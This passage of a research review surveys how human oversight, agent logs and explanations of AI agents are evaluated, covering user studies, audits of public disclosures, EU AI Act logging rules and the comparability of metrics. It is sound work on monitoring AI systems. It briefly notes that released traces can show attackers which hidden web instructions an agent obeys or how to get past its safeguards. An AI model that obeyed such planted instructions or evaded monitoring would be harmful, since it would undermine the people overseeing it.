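Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check the work, such as running their own tests) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Activity alone did not reliably predict success. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

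Showing people more evidence can make them less trusting without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that breaks a language model's answers about scientific papers into claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer left out. The tool answers questions rather than carrying out long tasks, but its display resembles the support links in a provenance graph. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used it to edit one model-written draft and ordinary source citations to edit another.

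Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

Reliance = 1 − (word edits) / (words in the longer version)

The count excludes common words such as "the". If a participant replaces 50 words of a 200-word draft with 50 others, reliance is 0.75.

| | Source citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
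| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

The drop in trust was small to medium (effect size 0.44), but participants kept about as much of the model's text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this continued reliance to time pressure and the effort of rewriting. However, their measure can't be used to tell whether the reliance was appropriate. A participant who corrected one false number would score close to 1, while one who rewrote accurate sentences in a different style would score much lower.

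### Stepping in and finishing the job

An explanation may help a supervisor see a problem that she still can't fix. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested people's ability to do both with AGDebugger, which lets a developer rewind a run, edit a message and continue from there. Six participants looked for errors in two failed GAIA runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that only displayed the log. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mostly because they could edit messages, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions.

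Eight other participants received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the correct answer. Two succeeded. All eight edited at least one message, and on average they rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness. This part had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded without the tool. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the agents could behave differently on every rerun.

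The study by He and colleagues did have comparison groups, and it found that stepping in can help or hurt. On the travel task, participants who could correct the assistant's actions got the correct result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. But when the original plan was good, letting people edit it lowered its average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5, a harm that a study using only faulty runs would have missed. Across all six tasks, the assistant succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% of the time when people could change both plans and actions.

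People supervising an agent can also prevent harm by stopping it too often. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate users. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. This is safe but leaves the task unfinished, so researchers need to count completed tasks as well as avoided harms. Eight participants also said they often missed the agent's actions because they had to switch between its written plan and the live browser.

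Studies of people working with an AI also need to compare their joint results with those of the AI alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested question answering rather than agents, people who consulted a language model were no more accurate than the model alone. When the model did not present arguments for both possible answers, they were less accurate, at 69% compared with 75%. If the same were true of the airline's supervisor, the company would get better decisions without her, whatever she thought of the explanations.

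### Who took part, and for how long

Most of these studies are too small to detect modest benefits. With 12 participants who each try both displays, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its true size is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, the figure for accuracy in the Magentic-UI study, would require roughly 240 people. If a study of 12 people finds no clear improvement, that is therefore weak evidence that the display doesn't help. PaperTrail, with 26 participants, could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

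The participants are rarely the people who would do the job. Nine of the 14 people in the AGDebugger study were graduate students. *AgentStepper* (2026), which tests a debugger for software agents, recruited six computer science students and six PhD candidates. Students may be reasonable substitutes for junior developers, but auditors have different knowledge and different reasons to be suspicious. Skill clearly mattered in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Even PaperTrail's experienced researchers worked outside their own subjects, because the study excluded people who knew the papers well.

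The sessions are also short, and participants know they are there to judge. In the final Magentic-UI study, they had about five minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong. A supervisor who sees one wrong quote in 50 would probably pay less attention. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The one-in-11 result comes from only six people, so it needs repeating. Oversight at work may be even more casual. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

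How to interpret a result depends on whether participants could also see the raw log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace in both displays, and everyone consulted it at some point, so their study measures what the extra material adds to the trace. *From Watching to Steering* showed the trace in only one format per question, which gives a cleaner comparison of the formats, but a developer at work could open both. Access to the log would matter most when an explanation leaves something out, such as the narrative without the waiver. If the supervisor also has the log, the result depends on whether the narrative makes her curious enough to open it.

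### Why ratings still matter

An explanation can't help a supervisor who won't read it. Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings are essential, since people's opinions of an explanation may affect whether they adopt it. Users of Magentic-UI complained that its text and screenshots were repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a run after missing the point the first time. PaperTrail had a lower usability score, so researchers with a deadline might return to plain citations.

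In the second Magentic-UI study, participants on average ranked the full trace last of four displays for overall preference, but those asked which display best supported checking ranked it first. A company that considered only preference would drop the display that people thought was best for finding errors, but if it kept that display, its staff might avoid using it.

Some self-reports are also related to performance. In the coding study, 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their own thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. They may have felt thorough because they had found it, but thoroughness ratings still distinguished success from failure better than confidence ratings did.

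Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring both people's beliefs and their performance, then checking whether the two match. In the final Magentic-UI study, the confidence ratings revealed the new display's main danger, and without them the display would have looked slightly faster and otherwise harmless.

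## Audits of what developers publish about their agents

Customers, journalists and regulators often have only what a developer has published about an agent, whereas participants in oversight studies can see a log or an explanation. Some researchers therefore audit these public documents, without running any agents, and count what developers disclose.

### Choosing and coding 30 agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, compared the list with other directories of agents, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. An agent had to pass three sets of criteria:

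- **Agency (all four required):** it works with little oversight, pursues a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, can change things in its environment, and copes with vague instructions.
- **Impact (any one):** it attracts at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, its developer is worth at least $1 billion, or its developer belongs to one of several industry and transparency initiatives.
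- **Practicality (all three):** it is open to the public, works without software engineering, and can do general-purpose tasks.

The agent in the invented airline run would not qualify for the Index, because it does only one kind of job. A platform that an airline could use to build such an agent might qualify, and the Index includes several, such as Salesforce Agentforce.

Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents (1,350 in total), covering the product, the company, the technical design, users' control over the agent, its interactions with other systems, and safety. They divided the work by field rather than by agent, which helps keep the entries comparable. Another annotator reviewed each entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 fields (2.7%) by discussion. As with TRAIL's error labels, this kind of review does not measure how closely two people working independently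 would agree.

The annotators read documentation, websites, papers and company policies, and looked at the agents' interfaces where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None" only when they could confirm something was absent, and "None found" when they found no public information. An agent with "None found" under monitoring may therefore have good monitoring that nobody has described publicly.

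Staufer and colleagues sent developers draft entries on December 12, 2025 and asked for corrections by January 11. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments, so most entries rest on the annotators' searches alone.

### Counts for traces, monitoring and evaluations

| What the public information shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
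| Summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The first two rows come from a field that records how users can see an agent's actions, either live or afterwards. What users see can omit much of what the developer stores. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. No field covers how long a developer keeps its logs, whether a customer can export them, or whether they are complete.

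"Usage monitoring" also covers less than its name suggests. According to the entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can see how much context the agent has used. This helps them manage a long session, but the airline couldn't use a similar display to find out why its agent charged $90.

One finding does concern the integrity of evidence. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website verify that a request came from it. A hotel could use such a signature to prove that a request came from the airline's agent, but the signature would not show why the agent sent it or whether the agent's own log was intact.

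A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks and the tests it went through. The number of agents that have one depends on what counts as a system card. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but in their case study of ChatGPT Agent they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one. The entry for Claude Code may explain the difference. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those fields refer to the system card of Opus 4.5, a model that runs it. Under the annotation guide, tests of a model alone do not count unless the developer puts them in the context of the agent, which leaves room for judgment.

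Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing for three agents and no information about it for 23, which leaves four in neither group. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of the four, because a security firm tried to break into it but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

These ambiguities are small compared with the overall gap in safety information. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 227 (17%) of all 1,350 fields. If both counts follow the same rule, only 92 of the 1,110 fields outside the safety category (8%) lacked it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

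### Disclosure and log quality

Suppose two companies sell rebooking agents to airlines. The first publishes a system card and shows customers every step as it happens, but its software cuts off long tool outputs before storing them, so the fee waiver from step 3 is lost. The second publishes nothing, but it stores the full input and output of every step. An audit of public documents would rank the first company higher, but an investigator with access to both companies' logs could explain the overcharge only from the second company's log.

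Customers can still use the count to see whether they can find out anything without the company's help. Regulators can also use it to see which topics companies leave out when disclosure is voluntary. It can't replace the measures of completeness and correct links, because those require the log itself.

Counts are hard to compare between years too, because only nine fields carried over unchanged from the previous Index, which covered 67 agents under broader criteria. An agent's entry can also improve because its developer wrote a help page, even if the agent and its logs haven't changed.

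In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated 13 companies, rather than individual agents, on 100 indicators. Most concern how the company builds, releases and monitors its flagship foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products. A few indicators relevant to agents cover the agent protocols the model supports, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and its "intermediate tokens", such as the reasoning it writes before an answer. Two others cover a versioning protocol and a change log, which would help a researcher who finds different behaviour in two logs with the same model name. None of the 100 is specifically about the logs of an agent's runs.

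Readers can therefore infer little about any one agent from a company's high score. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents, including IBM's watsonx agent, which can run autonomously. Both findings can be right, because IBM may disclose a lot about its models and less about one product.

The scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't. For six of the others, Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves, using an AI agent to look for material they had missed. The average score fell from 58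 to about 41, but the researchers had replaced many indicators and made several harder to meet, so the drop does not reflect changes in company behaviour alone.

### Which traces outsiders can read

Benchmark traces are easier to obtain than traces from real customers. Kirgis and colleagues name three leaderboards that have begun to release logs along with results: SWE-bench, its harder successor SWE-bench Pro, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. They also read public logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for their study.

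A released log may still lack information that a reader needs. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold supplies the tools and prompts, and the model's provider may add a system prompt, so reconstructing the exact inputs can be hard. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and the decision it made. Without these, an outsider could follow every step of a failed run but not find out whether the grader was wrong.

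Reasoning is often available only as a summary. The Index describes Claude Code's reasoning as visible but summarised, so reasoning listed as visible there may not be the model's full text. Monitorability scores based on full reasoning may not apply to such summaries.

Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and model developers to give three reasons for withholding traces: contamination, trade secrets and privacy.

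Publishing traces of successful runs can contaminate a benchmark, because such traces usually contain solutions that later agents may find online or later models may train on. In tests on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, agents found write-ups on the web that contained the exact answers.

A trace can expose trade secrets, such as the prompts and tools that make a scaffold work. A competitor could copy these, or train its own model to imitate the recorded reasoning and actions. Companies therefore have a reason to hide the reasoning in particular, even though it may help an auditor more than the final answer would.

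Privacy matters most for traces of real use. Traces from τ-bench raise much less concern because the customer is simulated. Contamination is a concern for benchmarks, so it doesn't justify refusing a real customer the trace of her own booking.

Security is another reason to withhold traces. Attackers can learn from them which hidden instructions on a web page an agent will obey, or how to get past its safeguards. Staufer and colleagues considered a milder version of this risk, since their list of undocumented safety measures could point attackers to vulnerable products. They published the list because it relied on already public information.

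Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This would meet most of the objections, but somebody would have to decide which evaluators are independent and what to redact. Members of the public would have no access and would have to trust the evaluators' account.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The logging duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An airline's rebooking agent would probably not be one. For high-risk systems, four articles matter here:

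| Article | What it requires | Does it test the quality of the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation | Partly, because the log has to serve these purposes, but there is no score or threshold |
| 13 | Instructions for use, including, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | No, it concerns the documentation |
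| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise | No, it concerns retention |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, monitors its operation and keeps the logs under its control for at least as long | No, it concerns use and retention |

Article 12 requires logs that can be used to identify risks. If a recruitment agent's log recorded when the agent ran but not which applicants it rejected, a regulator could argue that it failed this requirement. It is less clear whether a log that loses 5% of tool outputs would comply. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match.

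The words "under its control" could matter a great deal for agents because several companies may each hold part of an agent's records. Staufer and colleagues describe many enterprise agents as the joint product of a platform and the business that configures it, often running on a third company's model. In hiring, the model's provider might hold the full reasoning, the platform the tool calls, and the employer the applicant database. Each could keep its own part for six months and still leave a rejected applicant without a complete account, particularly if she complained after the six months had passed.

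These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### Standards for logging

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and two that deal with logging are in preparation. One is an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. The other is European, and its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

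VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says the European draft refers to the international one and is intended to become a harmonised standard under the Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European draft's topics closely follow Articles 12 and 13. They include using risk management to choose which events to record, supporting monitoring after release, and telling deployers about the logs in the instructions for use.

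*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. The iTeh entry, which dates from an earlier stage, lists June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. That date would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

The scope of the international standard and the topics of the European one cover what a system should record and how. That should make logs more uniform and easier to check, and a requirement to select events by risk goes beyond asking whether a log exists. But neither description mentions a way to measure how many of the required events a log actually captures. For example, a company could configure its system to record every fee waiver but lose some of the records when the network fails.

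IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and incident investigators. A system can therefore rank high for investigators and low for users, which a single transparency score would not show. For users, documentation and training material are enough at the lower levels, but at higher levels the system itself has to explain what it has just done, or what it would do in a situation the user describes.

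An assessor can test whether such a function exists, which is stricter than checking for a web page about it. But a level doesn't measure how accurate the explanations are. If the customer asked the airline's agent why it had charged her $90 and it replied that the standard change fee applied, the agent would have provided an explanation on request. The assessor would have to compare that explanation with the log to find out that it was wrong.

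## Why results from different studies cannot be compared

The airline can't use published scores to decide whether its staff should work from raw logs, structured reports or written narratives. GPT-4o found the faulty step in 30% of TraceElephant's runs, Vineis and colleagues' full pipeline had an NFI of 0.82, and people who saw a flowchart recognised 39% of an agent's wrong answers. These figures measure different things on different runs, and nobody has a way to convert one into another.

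### What benchmarks release

Comparison would be easier if benchmarks supplied both traces and labels showing which evidence supports which claim. Wang and colleagues rated 25 benchmark entries on both. Sixteen entries have the top rating for releasing traces, five have a middle rating and four release no traces. For evidence labels, only four have the top rating, ten have a middle rating and 11 have no labels.

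No benchmark has the top rating for both evidence labels and agent traces. The four with the best evidence labels test whether sources support a text, and none of them involves tool calls. Researchers can therefore test citations on one set of benchmarks and agents' traces on another, but they can't test a full chain of evidence through an agent's run.

The top rating for labels requires a label for every instance and a metric calculated from those labels. ALCE, a benchmark of answers with citations, qualifies because it labels individual claims and scores the precision and recall of the citations. With the labels alone, it would have a middle rating. The ratings cover only whether a feature is present, not how good it is.

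Wang and colleagues also sort the entries into six families and rate each family on seven capabilities. For each capability, a family gets the rating of its best member. For example, the provenance and security family has nine members and gets the top rating for memory because of one of them. This rule makes coverage look better than it is, particularly for large families. A bottom rating is more informative, since it means no member covers the capability.

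Even under this generous rule, no family has the top rating for provenance relations or recovery. To earn it for relations, a benchmark would have to label at least three of the nine types of link, and the best ones label only one. To earn it for recovery, a benchmark would have to score whether a repair, such as refunding the airline's overcharged customer, worked. Some benchmarks come close by scoring whether a model can locate a failure or block an unsafe action, but none scores the repair itself.

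The catalogue leaves out several benchmarks relevant to agent transparency, including Who&When, AgentRx and TraceElephant. Adding them would probably not change either result, because their labels mark a faulty step or component rather than several types of link.

### The main studies side by side

| Study | Approach varied | Held fixed | Runs | Reference standard | Judge or reader | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
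| Chaduvula and colleagues | Trace rubric or SHAP | Airline runs | 50 airline, 33 AssistantBench | Benchmark's grade | GPT-5 | Prevalence ratio, SHAP value |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reading the log whole, by halves or by steps | Log and model | 184 failed runs | Three experts' labels | Mainly GPT-4o | Step and component accuracy |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Model that reads the trace | Trace | 148 traces | Four annotators' labels | Eight models | Joint accuracy, category F1 |
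| Barke and colleagues | With or without a list of violations | Trace and model | 170 failed runs | Three annotators' labels | GPT-5 | Step accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Contents of the log | Runs and model | 220 failed runs | Three annotators' labels | GPT-4o | Step and component accuracy |
| Vineis and colleagues | Pipeline, prompted report or direct narrative | Trace and model | 548, of which 32 have a human reference | A person's reconstruction of the trace | People and an LLM judge | NFI, quality ratings |
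| Pan and colleagues | Agent that wrote the explanation | Bugs and reader | 297 bugs, five agents | Developers' fix and executed code | GPT-5-mini | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Bürger and colleagues | A fact in the input | Model and question | Repeated answers to single questions | Change in the answers | LLM judge | Corrected mention rate |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (final study) | Original or new display | Access to the full trace | 96 judgments by 12 people | Known correct answers | People | Accuracy, time, confidence |
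| Staufer and colleagues | None | 45 fields | None; documents on 30 agents | Public information | Seven annotators | Counts of disclosures |

A comparison within one row can be sound because the researchers kept most other things the same. Almost everything differs between rows, so a difference between two studies' scores could come from the meaning of the metric, the runs and agents, the reader, or the information and computing power each method received.

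### One word for several quantities

Studies differ most clearly in what they mean by "faithfulness". Raza and colleagues use it to mean agreement with a system's actual computation, while Vineis and colleagues test agreement with the trace. In *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models, it means the extent to which retrieved documents support the claims in an answer.

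Peter Clark gave "faithful" another meaning in a talk at a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar, reported in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025). He called an explanation faithful if the model, when asked, accepts each fact and inference in it. Such an explanation shows why a conclusion is valid but does not have to describe how the model reached it.

These definitions could give different verdicts on the sentence "The agent charged $60 because the fare rules set that fee for economy tickets":

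| Faithful to | Test | Likely result in the airline run |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | Rerun step 5 without the fare rule | Unknown until someone does it |
| The trace | Compare the sentence with the six steps | Partly faithful, because it omits the waiver |
| The retrieved material | Look for the fee in the tool outputs | Faithful, unless the checker also considers the waiver |
| What the model accepts | Ask the model about each part | Faithful, if the model still overlooks the waiver |

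"Accuracy" can also refer to different measures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a reader can choose the wrong step but still blame the right agent, so step accuracy and agent accuracy need not rise and fall together. Even step accuracies from two studies may not be comparable, because annotators in different studies look for different kinds of error.

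Scores may not be comparable even when studies use the same formula. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that published BLEU scores are not comparable, because programs differ in how they split text into tokens, smooth the counts and treat capital letters.

### How a ranking can flip

The choice of metric can also change which approach scores higher. Suppose two explanations of the airline run are both accurate. One is a four-page report of all six steps, with every tool input and output. The other is a short note stating that the agent looked up the booking and the fare rules and received the airline's waiver of the change fee, but still quoted and charged $90, so the airline owes the customer $60. The note leaves out the search for Saturday flights at step 4.

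If researchers count the steps covered, the report scores 6/6 and the note 5/6. If they give 20 staff members two minutes to work out the refund, perhaps 17 succeed with the note and only 8 with the report. But the report is the better explanation for a developer who wants to know whether the agent missed a cheaper seat.

Zhang and colleagues found a real reversal when they compared three ways for GPT-4o to read the same logs. It read the whole log at once, repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake, or judged one step at a time. These are the results for the hand-crafted system's runs:

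| How GPT-4o read the log | Right component | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 19.8% | 43.1% |
| By halves | 44.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Step by step | 33.6% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 33.6% |

Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step and worst for finding the component. It also lost its lead once an answer two steps away counted as correct. There were only 58 of these longer runs, so the gaps in exact-step accuracy amount to about two runs. The 126 shorter runs give stronger evidence of the reversal between step and component. On those runs, GPT-4o with the reference answer found the exact step twice as often when it read step by step as when it read the whole log, but it found the right component much less often (35.2% against 54.3%).

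### Different runs and different readers

Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's run can range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps. The position of the error matters as well as the length of the run. Chen and colleagues divided the faulty steps in Magentic-One's runs into early, middle and late thirds. Step accuracy was 8% for early faults, 19% for middle ones and 52% for late ones. Later faults more often left concrete signs, such as web information that didn't match.

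This reader would therefore score about 17% on a benchmark with 80% early faults and 20% late ones, and about 43% if the proportions were reversed. Fault position made little difference for the other two systems in the study, so a single correction for it would not work across agents.

Changing the model that reads the log can alter the results just as much. When OpenAI's o1 read the whole log, it found the exact step more often than GPT-4o did (10.3% against 4.4%) but the right component less often (41.4% against 54.3%). The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Zhang and colleagues had to reword the original prompt after OpenAI's policy checks flagged it. They found that the ranking of the three reading methods was mostly the same across models, so rankings within a study may still hold for a new model even if the scores change.

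An LLM judge may not prefer the same explanations as people. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, people gave positive overall ratings more often to narratives based on prompted reports than to those written directly from the trace, while the LLM judge favored those written from the trace. A team that relied on the judge alone would have picked the method that people liked less, though the samples are small (31 and 23 narratives).

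The way researchers present the material can also influence LLM judges. Lucas and colleagues cite an estimate that judges' preference for whichever answer comes first shifts results by 5 to 15 percentage points. Two studies using the same judge could therefore disagree because they showed the answers in different orders.

### Unequal information and budgets

Some comparisons give one method more information than another. For example, Chaduvula and colleagues let GPT-5 read each trace but gave SHAP only six labels per run.

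Methods can also differ in how much computation they use. Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid that reads the whole log to pick a component, then checks only that component's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of the hand-crafted system's runs, the best of their four methods. But it used 149,177 tokens, compared with 17,106 for reading the whole log once. With that many tokens, a developer could read the whole log eight times and take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well that would work.

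Methods can use different amounts of computation even when they all use the same model. Vineis and colleagues' pipeline calls the model at each step of the trace, while their direct method makes one call per attempt. The pipeline's advantage may come from its structure, the extra calls, or both. Comparing the methods with equal computation would help separate these effects.

### What happened in explainable AI

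Researchers had similar problems with methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each feature's contribution to a single prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

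*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of six methods on four benchmarks. Median rank correlations between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable were below 0.5, but the methods often made different comparisons. For the airline run, one method might compare the $90 quote with what the agent would quote if the fare rule were missing, while another might compare it with what the agent would quote if a typical fee replaced the $60 fee. Their scores could differ even if both were correct. Disagreement between two methods is informative only if they explain the same output and make the same comparison.

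Some disagreement would remain even then. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements all at once, so researchers have to decide which ones matter most.

Metrics for judging explanations also disagree. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that they are inconsistent and seem to measure different aspects of an explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an example with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter to a model's decision. Random highlighting, which explains nothing about the decision, beat Grad-CAM on a metric that rewards a fast fall in the model's performance.

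### Shared metrics or metrics tied to a purpose

One response is to agree on a few metrics and use them everywhere. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four:

- **D:** the difference in performance between the agent's model and the logic given as its explanation.
- **R:** the number of rules in the explanation.
- **F:** the number of input features it uses.
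- **S:** its stability.

For R and F, an explanation loses points when it gets too long:

penalty = λ × max(0, n − c)

Here n is the number of rules or features, c is the number allowed without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each extra one. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02.

Rosenfeld argues that these metrics avoid confirmation bias because they don't depend on the task or the explanation method. A user study's design, however, may make a poor explanation look effective. He also cites a study of 3,800 people in which more detailed explanations made performance worse. He considers people's satisfaction weak evidence if the explanation follows a different logic from the agent's.

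Rosenfeld's metrics fit a set of decision rules better than an account of an agent's run. D requires an explanation that can make its own predictions, which a written account of the airline run cannot do. If each statement counts as a rule, the short narrative that leaves out the waiver would score better on R than an accurate one that includes it. Rosenfeld also leaves λ and c to be set through theory or user studies, and expects suitable values of c to depend on the goal and task, so the scores still depend on the explanation's purpose.

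Lucas and colleagues start from the purpose of transparency instead. They argue that transparency is always "for someone", since a display that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a compliance officer. In their framework, they recommend different metrics for technical experts, subject experts and compliance officers. For the airline, this could mean scoring developers on finding the faulty step and customers on working out the refund.

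Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted more standard practice because explanation methods are hard to compare without it. They also wanted researchers to choose criteria that suit the task, since it is rarely possible to do well on all of them. As a compromise, they set out to make the experimental designs reusable. For each criterion, they began to specify a definition, the source of the data and whether the measure is subjective or objective. For example, researchers measure perceived understanding with a questionnaire and actual understanding by testing what a person knows about the system.

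Shared metrics are somewhat less relevant to particular readers. They also give developers a fixed target, and Lucas and colleagues cite the criticism that optimising for benchmarks creates a false sense of progress. Metrics designed for a specific purpose prevent comparison between studies and make it easier for researchers to pick a measure that favours their own method. The number of such metrics can also grow quickly. At the seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, many with overlapping or ambiguous names.

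The case for shared metrics is stronger for logs than for explanations. Two studies could count missing events in the same way, because the airline's log either contains the waiver or doesn't, no matter who reads it. But how clear an explanation of the waiver is depends on whether the reader is a developer or the customer, and a single score for both would hide the difference.

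## What a common protocol would need

Teams could compare their results if they tested explanations on the same runs, under the same conditions, and reported the same scores. Published studies and guides already contain many of the necessary parts. The protocol below combines them and fills some of the gaps.

| Step | Taken from published work | Added here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the reader and the decision | Choosing a purpose first (Kirgis and colleagues) and naming a main outcome (Vineis and colleagues) | Naming one reader and one decision |
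| 2. Freeze a shared set of runs | Releasing logs with benchmarks (Kirgis and colleagues) | Successes, natural failures and planted faults in one set |
| 3. Give every approach equal conditions | Same traces and model, with direct prompting as a baseline (Vineis and colleagues) | Equal budgets, and the raw log as another baseline |
| 4. Report separate scores | Separate figures for links of different origin (Wang and colleagues) | The choice of six scores |
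| 5. Check the judge against people | Human labels for a validation set (Dubois and colleagues) | Separate error rates for each approach |
| 6. Pair by run and cluster by task | Both, in the tests by Vineis and colleagues | Setting the number of runs in advance |
| 7. Publish the evidence | Logs, with redaction and controlled access (Kirgis and colleagues) | A list of what the team redacted |

Suppose an airline is deciding whether its complaints staff should read a structured report of the agent's run or a direct narrative when a customer disputes a charge. The figures for this comparison are invented.

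### The decision and the runs

The complaints staff have to decide how much, if anything, the airline owes the customer, so the main score is the share of refund decisions they get right. If the readers were developers, the main score might be how often they find the faulty step, and a different approach could score best.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend asking deployers which failures matter and how many they can tolerate. This airline handles 1,000 complaints a month. Before anyone sees a result, it writes down that a difference of 10 percentage points, or 100 decisions a month, would justify changing what staff read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, likewise asks evaluators to commit in advance to the outputs, subgroups and baseline comparisons they will report.

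The airline then chooses 25 customer-service tasks from τ-bench's airline and retail sets, after removing tasks with faulty answers. Four agents attempt each task once, which gives 100 runs. Of these, 50 are correct, 35 fail naturally and 15 fail because of a planted fault. The airline uses the correct runs to check whether an explanation leads staff to pay refunds that nobody is owed. The planted faults have known locations, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the airline reports results for the two kinds separately.

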